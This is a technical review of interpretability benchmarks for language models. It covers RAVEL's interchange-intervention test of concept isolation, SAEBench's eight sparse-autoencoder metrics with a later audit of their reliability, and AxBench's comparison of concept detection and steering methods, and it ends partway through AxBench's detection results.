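# Benchmarking interpretability methods: RAVEL, SAEBench and AxBench

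## Sparse autoencoders and the RAVEL test of concept isolation

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Much of this work on language models is a search for internal quantities that represent concepts, such as the country a city is in or the sentiment of a sentence. Many methods are said to find such quantities, and from 2024 researchers built benchmarks to test whether they do. RAVEL (February 2024) measures whether a method can change one fact about a thing without changing related facts. SAEBench (beta version December 2024, paper March 2025) runs a range of tests on one popular method, the sparse autoencoder. AxBench (January 2025) compares how well methods detect concepts and steer a model's output towards them.

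All three work on activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In Llama2-7B, the model in the original RAVEL experiments, this list has 4,096 entries, which researchers loosely call neurons.

A neural network can represent concepts along directions that do not line up with its neurons, so assuming that each neuron stands for one concept can fail. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) give a toy example in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Their network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only when both are 1. It gets every case right, but its two hidden neurons hold the input pair rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron blends both inputs. For the input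 (0, 1), the neurons' values are −0.34 and 0.94. Rotating these values back by 20 degrees recovers the two inputs exactly, one on each coordinate. Many researchers also suspect that a large model represents more concepts than it has neurons, in which case no rotation could give each concept its own axis.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find such directions without knowing the concepts in advance. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, give the standard form:

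$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_x) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ the SAE's reconstruction of it. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one unit of the dictionary, a latent, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that latent's direction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

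The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the summed strengths of all the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest latents. The number of latents is the SAE's width, and the average number active on a token is its L0 (a low L0 means high sparsity). Researchers hope that training also produces latents that correspond to concepts, although nothing in the loss refers to concepts.

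Training a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of unlabelled latents. In automated labelling, a language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and writes a short description of the latent. A model then uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on new text, and the description's score is the similarity between the predicted and real activations. *CE-Bench* (2025) traces this scheme to work by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023.

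A linear probe is trained on labeled data. Researchers collect texts that do and do not contain a concept, then train a linear classifier to distinguish the two groups using only the model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it. Steering comes closer to testing whether it does. Researchers change the activations as the model generates text, for instance by adding a multiple of a latent's direction, and check whether the concept appears in the output.

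Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so nobody can check an SAE's dictionary against one. Reconstruction error and L0 are easy to compute, but they are only proxy metrics, because an SAE can do well on both and still split a concept over many latents or mix two concepts in one. A benchmark therefore needs another source of ground truth, and RAVEL uses facts about the world.

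### How RAVEL works

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), short for "Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models", covers five types of entity, each with at least four attributes. The types are cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of the 3,552 cities, for example, has a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and timezone. Some prompts query an attribute ("Paris is in the continent of"), and others are Wikipedia sentences that only mention the entity.

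Huang and colleagues then kept only the entities and prompt templates on which Llama2-7B did best, because there is little sense in looking for where a model stores a city's continent if it cannot name that continent. This left 2,800 entities, with an average accuracy between 94.3% and 97.1% depending on the entity type. Anyone who runs RAVEL on another model has to repeat this filtering.

RAVEL splits its data in two ways. The entity split assigns half of the entities to training and a quarter each to development and test, with the same templates throughout, so a method has to work on entities absent from its training data. The context split divides the templates instead and keeps the entities the same.

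The measurement itself is an interchange intervention. Suppose a method has picked out the part of the activation that is meant to hold "continent". That part may be a set of neurons, a set of latents or a subspace (the span of a few directions). The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "Tokyo is a large city", and record the value of the continent part at the last token of the city's name.
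2. Run the model on a base prompt, "Paris is in the continent of", and overwrite the continent part with the recorded value. Leave the rest of the activation as it was.
3. Read the model's next token. If the method has found the continent, the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia".
4. Repeat the swap on a base prompt about something else, "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

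The advantage over an arbitrary change to the activation is that the overwritten part only ever takes values that occur on real inputs.

Two scores follow. Write $A$ for the target attribute, $E$ for the base entity and $E'$ for the source entity. Cause is the share of interventions after which a prompt about $A$ yields the source's value, $A_{E'}$. Iso (for isolation) is the share after which a prompt about some other attribute still yields the base's value, averaged over all the other attributes. The headline score is their mean:

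$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Iso})$$

In the Paris example, "Asia" and "French" count as 1 and 1, for a Disentangle score of 1. "Asia" and "Japanese" count as 1 and 0, because the swap changed the language as well as the continent. When the language part is swapped instead, the right answers are "Japanese" and "Europe".

These definitions imply that an intervention that changes nothing scores about 50 out of 100, though Huang and colleagues do not report this figure. Its Cause is near 0, apart from pairs that happen to share a value, and its Iso equals the model's ordinary accuracy. With accuracies of 94% to 97%, the mean is roughly 48, so a score in the high forties is not evidence of partial success.

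### The 2024 scores

Huang and colleagues tried each method on the activation at the last token of the entity's name and reported the best test scores, in percent:

| Method | Supervision | Entity split | Context split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap of the whole activation | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | None | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | None | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
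| Mask over neurons | Counterfactual outputs | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Counterfactual outputs | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task mask | Counterfactual outputs | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task DAS | Counterfactual outputs | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The supervision column needs careful reading. PCA, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and the SAE learned their directions without labels. But to choose the latents that mean "continent", Huang and colleagues trained a sparse linear classifier on the labels and kept the latents to which it gave weight. The probe was trained on the attribute's correct value for each entity. The last four methods had stronger supervision because they were trained on the output the model should give after each swap.

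DAS, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that information directly. It looks for $k$ orthogonal directions, the rows of a matrix $W$, and swaps only what lies in their span:

$$h \leftarrow (I - W^\top W)\,h_{\text{Paris}} + W^\top W\,h_{\text{Tokyo}}$$

The directions start random. The model runs with the swap in place, the loss measures how far its output is from "Asia", and gradient descent adjusts $W$ while the language model stays fixed. In the toy network above, DAS would have to find the 20-degree rotation. Plain DAS optimises for Cause only. Multi-task DAS, introduced in the RAVEL work, adds a loss for each other attribute that penalises changes to its answer. It therefore trains on the same quantity that the benchmark scores, though on different entities or templates, so we should expect it to score best.

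The SAE's scores are about what an inert intervention would get, and the breakdown for cities in the entity split suggests that it was often close to inert, with an Iso of 81.9 and a Cause of only 23.7. For language, the swap produced the intended change 5% of the time. For country, it did so 70% of the time, but the other attributes were preserved in only 40% of cases. Multi-task DAS, the winning method, has the same weakness in places. On verbs, it had an Iso of 90.2 and a Cause of 8.8, which average to a Disentangle score of 49.5. Testers should therefore look at Iso and Cause separately and not rely on the mean alone.

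On the context split, linear probes could read nearly every attribute from the activations with close to perfect accuracy, but this did not ensure control over those attributes. Swapping the subspace that the adversarial probe had identified scored only 50.9.

No supervised method, including multi-task DAS, could separate country from language or latitude from longitude. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model may not store the two attributes in each pair separately. That seems reasonable, since methods with quite different training objectives failed on the same pairs, but it also means that nobody knows the highest score a method could reach. They also acknowledge that their results cover only one model and that they searched only one token position, although a model may spread an attribute over several tokens or layers.

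These scores are outdated. The SAE in the table had 16,384 latents and was trained on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type, a very small scale compared with the SAEs that laboratories released later. RAVEL is still in use, mostly in the version adapted for SAEBench. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), for example, applies that version to SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

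### Better SAEs, same comparison

An obvious objection to the 2024 table is that its SAE was trained in-house. Chaudhary and Geiger tested four publicly released SAEs for GPT-2 small, an old and weak model, and made the task as easy as they could. They used only 40 cities with single-token names, gave five worked examples in each prompt, and tried to separate only country from continent. They also changed the comparison by using the same counterfactual training to learn a mask, an on/off switch for each unit, for every method. Neurons served as the baseline and DAS as the upper reference point.

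At layer 1 the neurons scored 71 with country as the target and 72 with continent. DAS scored 94 and 96. The best SAE, from OpenAI, scored 73 on both, and the other three SAEs ranged from 43 to 59. At layer 5 the OpenAI SAE scored 70 on both targets, slightly below the neurons. Chaudhary and Geiger also plotted the do-nothing control described above, which they call an "empty intervention".

Part of the SAEs' problem was poor reconstruction. When Chaudhary and Geiger passed layer-1 activations through an SAE without swapping anything, the model still gave the right country 95% of the time with OpenAI's SAE, but only 56% with another and 1% with a third. A low RAVEL score can therefore mean that the latents mix concepts, or that the reconstruction lost information about the facts before any swap. Anyone running the test should first measure accuracy on the reconstruction alone.

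Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, repeated the comparison on newer models with much larger public SAEs, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. MIB, the "Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark", has one track for finding the parts of a network that carry out a task and another for locating single variables. The second track includes RAVEL's cities, with country, continent and language as the variables. Half of the base prompts query the targeted attribute and half do not, so a method that changes nothing again lands near 50. The scores below are percentages of correct outputs after the swap, averaged over layers:

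| Method | Gemma-2: continent / country / language | Llama-3.1: continent / country / language |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 / 57 / 62 | 75 / 58 / 63 |
| Mask over neurons | 66 / 53 / 54 | 68 / 53 / 58 |
| Mask over SAE latents | 64 / 49 / 53 | 64 / 50 / 55 |
| Swap of the whole activation | 48 / 49 / 45 | 53 / 47 / 47 |

The gaps between latents and neurons are small. At the best layer, rather than averaged across layers, latents on Gemma-2 score one point higher than neurons for continent and language, and nine points lower for country. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons for this purpose, and note that this agrees with AxBench, where SAEs performed poorly against simple steering baselines. Bad automated labels cannot explain the result here, because the latents and neurons were selected with the same supervised method.

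### How far to trust the supervised winners

Meanwhile, supervised methods kept improving. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second transformer that reads a description such as "the country of a city", chooses which tokens to intervene on and constructs the subspace. On Llama3-8B, multi-task DAS averaged 76.0 over the five entity types. HyperDAS reached 84.7 with a separate network for each type and 80.7 with one network for all, at about 2.4 times the training compute. A variant that had to treat base and source prompts symmetrically averaged 54.8 with one network for all types. This figure is misleading because it averages Iso and Cause scores, which for Nobel laureates were 98.8 and 2.0.

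A method this powerful might write the right answer into the model instead of finding where the model stores it. Sun and colleagues took this risk seriously and found a case of it. One version of HyperDAS learned to blend the activations of many tokens and scored about 94 under the loose conditions of training, but it failed completely when it had to match tokens one to one, as their evaluation requires.

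Later results add to this worry. In a 2025 competition built on MIB, one team added non-linear functions to DAS during training and raised the Llama-3.1 scores to about 84 for continent, 70 for country and 72 for language. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the gain but ask for more controls, because a flexible enough method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under mild conditions any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network if the mapping can take any form. In their experiments, near-perfect interchange scores appeared even in randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. Standard DAS allows only rotations, which rules out most of this freedom. For more flexible methods, a run on an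 untrained copy of the model seems to be the minimum control.

### Several concepts at once

RAVEL checks for side effects among the attributes of one entity. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025; final version at ACL, July 2026) tests whether steering one concept affects unrelated ones. To get perfect labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar, which also let them control how often any two concepts co-occurred. The text is much narrower than what SAEs are normally trained on, and it covers only those four concepts.

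On Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, probes identified the concepts better than SAEs did until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. Most SAE latents still responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents, and a probe on those latents generally stopped improving once it used about ten.

The researchers therefore expected that steering one concept would leave the others largely unchanged. For each value of a concept ("past tense", "positive sentiment"), they took the latent that correlated best with it, set it to five times its maximum, decoded, and added back the SAE's reconstruction error so that only the steering could cause a change. They then used a probe on the final layer to measure how much each concept had changed. They define selectivity as the effect on the target divided by the summed effects on all values of the other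 concepts. On Gemma-2-2B, mean selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.67 across SAE types and correlation levels. The sum covers seven to nine other values, so a selectivity of 0.25 means the average side effect was roughly half the intended effect, which is still large for concepts as unrelated as tense and domain.

One possible reason is that the latent that best detects a concept is not the one that controls it in the output. When Mueller, Lee and colleagues steered two latents together, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects ($R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00), so interference between latents is not the reason. Each latent still affected several concepts, which a test that measures only the steered concept would have missed.

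## SAEBench and how far its scores can be trusted

RAVEL tests a single property, which isn't enough for choosing between a dozen SAEs for the same model. Most researchers chose using two proxy metrics, L0 and reconstruction error, but an SAE can score well on both and still be useless. With unlimited width, it could give every distinct activation its own latent, reconstruct perfectly at an L0 of 1 and reveal nothing about the model. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies eight metrics to more than 200 SAEs and checks whether the SAEs that score best on the proxy metrics also score best on the benchmark.

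### The eight metrics

The metrics fall into four groups: reconstruction, interpretability, concept detection and disentanglement.

Loss recovered measures reconstruction by its effect on the model. The tester replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and records the model's loss at predicting the next token, $H^*$:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

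$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss with the original activation, and $H_0$ is the loss with zeros in its place. A score of 1 means that the model predicts as well with the reconstruction as with the original activation, and 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than zeros.

Automated interpretability measures how well an SAE's latents can be labelled automatically. GPT-4o-mini describes a latent, then uses the description to pick out which of 14 new passages activate it. Four of the passages do, and the other ten are chosen at random. The score is the model's accuracy over 1,000 latents. A judge that always answered "inactive" would score about 0.71 (ten out of 14), so the useful part of the scale seems to start near 0.7.

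Two metrics cover concept detection. The first, sparse probing, uses 35 yes/no tasks from five datasets, about things like a person's profession or a document's language. For each task, the tester finds the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, and trains a classifier on those latents alone. The main results use $k = 1$, so a high score means one latent roughly matches the concept.

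The sparsity objective encourages a fault called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake", but the SAE can use one fewer latent by adding the S direction to the "snake" latent and leaving the "starts with S" latent inactive on that word. This lowers L0 without worsening reconstruction. The "starts with S" latent might then be active on 95% of S words and inactive on an arbitrary 5%, which nobody could predict from its description. The same can happen wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal".

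Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption only for first letters. For each letter, they train a probe on the model's activations to find a direction for that letter. They then identify the SAE's main latents for the letter and calculate what share of the SAE's output along that direction comes from other latents. The score is one minus this share, so a high score means little absorption.

The remaining four metrics concern disentanglement. SAEBench's version of RAVEL differs so much from the original that the two sets of scores should not be compared. Huang and colleagues chose latents with a classifier trained on attribute labels. Karvonen and colleagues instead learn a mask over the latents from 7,000 swaps, half of which should change the model's answer and half should not. Chaudhary and Geiger also learned a mask. Karvonen and colleagues use only two of the five entity types, with three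 attributes each: country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for Nobel laureates. Their upper reference point, a mask trained jointly with multi-task DAS, scores 0.87.

The unlearning metric measures whether an SAE can help remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The tester selects latents that are often active on biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to a negative value whenever they activate. The model then answers questions about hazardous biology and about unrelated subjects such as history and geography. The score is based on the largest drop in biology accuracy among settings that keep at least 99% accuracy on the unrelated subjects. Gemma-2-2B performed well enough for only one of the existing test sets to be usable, so this metric is based on little data.

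Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a deliberately biased classifier. Its training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a probe that learns to tell professors from nurses also learns gender. The tester finds the latents most associated with gender, sets them to zero, and measures the probe's accuracy on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses:

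$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before the gender latents are set to zero, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the profession. Suppose that zeroing the latents raises the biased probe's accuracy from 60% to 74%, and that the probe trained on the profession gets 95%. The score is then (74 − 60) / (95 − 60) = 0.4, so zeroing the latents closed 40% of the accuracy gap between the two probes.

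Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this to datasets with several classes and no built-in bias. The tester trains one probe per profession and zeroes the latents most relevant to one profession. TPP is the targeted probe's drop in accuracy minus the average drop of the other probes. If the dentist probe loses 30 points and the others lose 5 (also invented numbers), TPP is 0.25. The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, so it would give good SAEs negative scores.

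SCR and TPP use zeroing because it is a stricter test than steering. Steering can change a model's behaviour by pushing a few latents hard, even if many others also carry the concept, but zeroing removes the concept only if the tester has found every latent that carries it. The result therefore depends on how many latents the tester zeroes. Karvonen and colleagues tried 5 to 500 and emphasised the results for 20.

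### Better scores from worse reconstruction

The experiment covered seven SAE designs, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. The SAEs were trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and of the much smaller Pythia-160M, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Six designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. ReLU SAEs use the standard penalty, TopK SAEs keep the $k$ strongest latents on each token, and BatchTopK SAEs keep the strongest across a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU SAEs change the activation function, Gated SAEs change the network structure, and P-anneal SAEs change the loss.

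Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, have a loss that sums several reconstruction errors, each calculated with a larger part of the dictionary. The first error might use 2,048 latents, the next 8,192, and the last all 32,768. The smallest part has to reconstruct activations on its own, which pushes its latents towards general concepts and works against absorption. If a "starts with S" latent in the smallest part doesn't fire on "snake", a specialised latent outside that part can't make up for it in that part's reconstruction.

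At L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), with a lead of 30–40% on SCR and absorption. On reconstruction they were behind TopK and BatchTopK, and at an L0 below 100 they ranked fifth of the seven designs, so anyone choosing by the proxy metrics would have rejected them. Above an L0 of 200 they were often no better than the rest, and on Pythia-160M they had no SCR lead. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for the SCR lead comes only from Gemma-2-2B.

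Wider SAEs reconstructed activations better, and their latents were easier to describe, but most designs got worse at keeping concepts apart. Absorption increased with width in all of them, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR fell in most. The researchers think this happens because a larger dictionary breaks a concept into ever narrower pieces. They also considered whether SCR fell because zeroing 20 latents changes a smaller fraction of a wide SAE, but when they zeroed more, most designs still declined with width. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on SCR as they grew. ReLU SAEs also improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, though from the lowest scores of any design, so the paper's statement that only Matryoshka SAEs improve on disentanglement is a little too strong.

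No single L0 suited every task. Low values tended to improve automated interpretability, while high values improved reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP scores and reduced absorption. Sparse probing and SCR scores were sometimes best at intermediate values. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They chose not to combine the eight metrics into one score, because the metrics have different scales and noise levels and any weighting would be arbitrary. A user who wants readable latents should also pick a different SAE from one who wants faithful reconstruction.

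### An audit by one of the benchmark's authors

In May 2026, one of SAEBench's co-authors published a test of the benchmark, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). It covers sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, plus sae-probes, a 113-dataset version of sparse probing added to SAEBench after the original paper. Chanin left out absorption, which he treats as a diagnosis of one fault, and unlearning, which needs chat models.

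Chanin began by scoring the same SAE, a public one for Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents, five times with different random seeds, so any spread in the scores was noise from the evaluation. If a tester scores two SAEs once each, their scores have to differ by more than 3.93 times the metric's standard deviation to be significantly different at the 95% level. The table gives this threshold for the main scores. The two rows for 20 latents were calculated by applying Chanin's formula to his standard deviations.

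| Score | Mean | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | about 0.03 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | about 0.06 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On TPP with 50 latents, an SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as this one for a single run to show that it was better. With 20 latents, it would have to score more than twice as high.

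Chanin then followed SAEs through training, assuming that a good metric should rise. He took 28 snapshots each of two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs over 1.5 billion tokens. Most metrics rose, but TPP fell for all four SAEs when he zeroed 50 or more latents. SCR at 20 latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by about 0.07 per billion tokens. These drops are not conclusive evidence against the metrics, since an SAE might actually split its concepts more as training goes on.

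For a harder comparison, he trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, using three seeds for each. Only seven of the 34 scores, counting every setting of every metric, reliably distinguished the variants. Four of the seven measured basic properties such as reconstruction error, and the other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's Disentangle score. For most of the rest, the training seed and the timing of the snapshot affected the score far more than the variant did. The average rank correlation between metrics also fell, from 0.44 on the four very different SAEs to 0.08 on the four similar ones.

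Neither test shows whether a metric measures quality, because checking that requires knowing the right answer. Chanin used SynthSAEBench, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known directions. Many of these form hierarchies in which a specific concept can occur only with its parent. He trained 35 SAEs on this data, matched their directions to the true ones, and checked whether the SAEs with closer matches also had higher benchmark scores. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text and a real model, so he could not include them.

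Sparse probing did well, with rank correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 on concepts the SAEs had room to learn. TPP's correlation at ten latents was −0.03. SCR's correlation fell from 0.65 at ten latents to −0.64 at 500, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even at ten latents, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, made from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Its correlation also ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across altered versions of the synthetic data, although those runs had only five trained SAEs each.

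Chanin concludes that nobody should use SCR or TPP. This seems right for TPP at any setting, but the case against SCR is weaker. Chanin treats ten latents as the standard setting, whereas Karvonen and colleagues emphasise 20. At 20, SCR still correlates positively with the truth on the synthetic data and its evaluation noise is modest, so its scores carry some information.

Dropping SCR and TPP would also make it harder to detect latents with the wrong directions. In a further check, Chanin shuffled the directions of a public SAE's latents, so that each latent was active at the right time but had the wrong effect on the model. Scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability barely changed, because they depend only on when latents are active. SCR and TPP fell to about zero, and RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A tester who wants latents for steering therefore learns little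 from the probing scores, and without SCR and TPP has to rely mostly on RAVEL.

### Which SAEBench results still stand

Three of the five metrics that Matryoshka SAEs won are weak support for them. These are SCR, TPP and sparse probing, and Karvonen and colleagues report that sparse probing scores fell within a narrow range. The other two are stronger evidence, because RAVEL did well in the audit and the margin on absorption, which the audit did not cover, was large. The audit's worst finding, the seven scores out of 34, concerns near-identical variants, and Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs differ more than that. The Matryoshka advantage is therefore probably real, though the evidence for it is narrower than "five of eight" suggests.

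The claim that most SAE designs disentangle concepts less well as they get wider has lost more of its support. It was based on absorption and SCR scores, with further evidence from TPP scores on a second set of SAEs, Gemma Scope, at widths of up to a million latents. Without SCR and TPP, the only evidence left is absorption, which was measured only on first letters.

Two other conclusions barely depend on the discredited metrics. Reconstruction is still a poor guide to performance on the other metrics, since P-anneal SAEs beat Gated SAEs on absorption but did worse on loss recovered. An L0 of 50 to 150 remains a sensible compromise, because changing L0 to improve automated interpretability worsens reconstruction, RAVEL and absorption scores.

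The finding that wider SAEs have more describable latents depends on automated interpretability, which is noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the sample of passages, the model that writes descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. For the type of score that SAEBench uses, the SAE's design explained 1% of the variance between individual scores on Pythia-160M and 15% on the larger Apertus-8B. The corpus explained 60% and 46% respectively, although some of that may reflect real differences, since a latent for program code should score badly on Wikipedia. Average scores varied much less, from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora on Pythia-160M. SAEBench averages over 1,000 latents and keeps the procedure fixed, so comparisons within SAEBench are fairly safe. It is less safe to compare scores between papers or to rely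 on lists of the "most interpretable" latents, which overlapped about as much as chance would predict when van der Ben and colleagues drew new passages.

An average over randomly chosen latents also gives rare and heavily used ones the same weight. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied more than 600 SAEs and found that the quarter of latents with the largest share of total activation scored slightly lower on the paper's interpretability test, at 61.8% against 64.1% for the others. These latents also had 1.64 times the average number of near-duplicates. Both results suggest that a plain average slightly overstates an SAE's quality, though the difference in interpretability scores is small.

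### Running the comparison

For a tester comparing SAEs now, the evidence supports the following procedure:

- Train the new SAE and its baselines on the same data at several L0 values between 20 and 200, and compare the whole curves. Many scores move with L0, so a single pair of SAEs may differ only in sparsity.
- Train each version from at least three seeds before crediting a difference to the design. Repeat the evaluation too. By Chanin's formula, averaging three runs lowers the minimum reliable difference from 3.9 standard deviations to about 2.3, and five runs lower it to about 1.5 (the paper prints 1.6 and 1.0, which do not follow from the formula).
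- Rank SAEs on reconstruction, sae-probes and RAVEL's Disentangle score. Do not rank on Cause or Iso separately, because both are much noisier than their mean: Cause needs a difference of 0.075. Use absorption to diagnose that fault, and leave out TPP. If comparison with older work requires SCR, zero no more than 20 latents.
- With any automated-interpretability score, report the corpus, how the passages were chosen, the number of draws and the model that wrote the descriptions.
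- Allow about 110 minutes per SAE on an RTX 3090 graphics card for a width of 16,000, plus two and a half hours of one-time setup. RAVEL takes 45 of the 110 minutes. The supplied RAVEL code works only for Gemma-2-2B, and Chanin had to patch it before it would run with a recent version of the transformers software library.

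## AxBench: steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another, while *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the ordinary ways of controlling a language model, prompting (asking for the concept in words) and fine-tuning (training the model further). It tests concept detection and steering on the same list of concepts.

### The data and the scores

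Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automated labels for Gemma Scope SAE latents on the website Neuronpedia. They used 500 labels for each of four layers: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Both models are the instruction-tuned versions. A typical concept is "terms related to apple trees". This choice of concepts ought to favour SAEs, because each concept is one that an SAE latent supposedly represents.

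For each concept, GPT-4o-mini generated 144 training examples. Half are responses that include the concept, and half are ordinary responses. The detection test also contains hard negatives, which use words related to the concept in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative might discuss savings banks.

In the detection test, a method scores every token in a text, and the highest token score becomes the text's score. AxBench then measures the method's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

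In the steering test, the model responds to ten everyday instructions per concept while the tester steers it. Five of the responses serve to choose the steering strength for that concept, and the other five count towards the score. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept ($c$), whether it follows the instruction ($i$) and whether it is fluent ($f$). The response's score is the harmonic mean of the three:

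$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}, \qquad S = 0 \text{ if any rating is } 0$$

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) includes two steered outputs that illustrate the scoring. In the first, the model was steered towards alcohol and asked for the French for "good evening". It answered correctly and added a warning about excessive drinking. The ratings were 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so the overall score, their harmonic mean, is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. In the second, the model was steered towards China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, but it described Beijing. It was rated 2 for concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for instruction, so its overall score is 0.

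The lowest score above zero is 1, which a response gets when all three ratings are 1. A method's average is therefore at least as large as its share of non-zero responses. SAEs averaged 0.165, so at least 83% of their steered responses were rated 0 on at least one of the three questions. AxBench averages below 1 mostly measure how often steering works at all.

### Three ways to get a direction

Difference-in-means takes the average activation over tokens in the texts with the concept and subtracts the average over tokens in the texts without it:

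$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

A token's detection score is the dot product $h \cdot w$. To steer, the tester adds a multiple of the direction $w$ to $h$ at each token, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha w$.

For an SAE, the detection score is the activation of the latent labeled with the concept. Steering adds a multiple of that latent's dictionary direction $d$, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$. A variant called SAE-A ignores the latents' labels and picks the latent with the highest AUROC on the training examples.

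Wu and colleagues introduced a third method, rank-1 representation fine-tuning (ReFT-r1), which learns one direction for both jobs. Its detection score is $\Psi(h_i) = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$. During training it adds $w$ at every token, scaled by the average of the $k$ highest detection scores in the text:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \Big(\tfrac{1}{k}\,\lVert \mathrm{TopK}(\Psi(h)) \rVert_1\Big)\, w$$

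The loss has two parts. One rewards the steered model for assigning high probability to the response containing the concept. The other penalises detection scores outside the top $k$, so that $w$ responds to only a few relevant tokens. At test time, a chosen steering strength replaces the average.

All three methods steer by adding one direction to the activations, so differences in their steering scores come from the directions they add.

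### What the scores show

Detection scores, averaged over the four layers, were as follows:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 |
| Prompting a language model to judge the text | 0.929 |
| SAE-A (latent chosen with labelled data) | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 |
| SAE (latent chosen by its label) | 0.695 |

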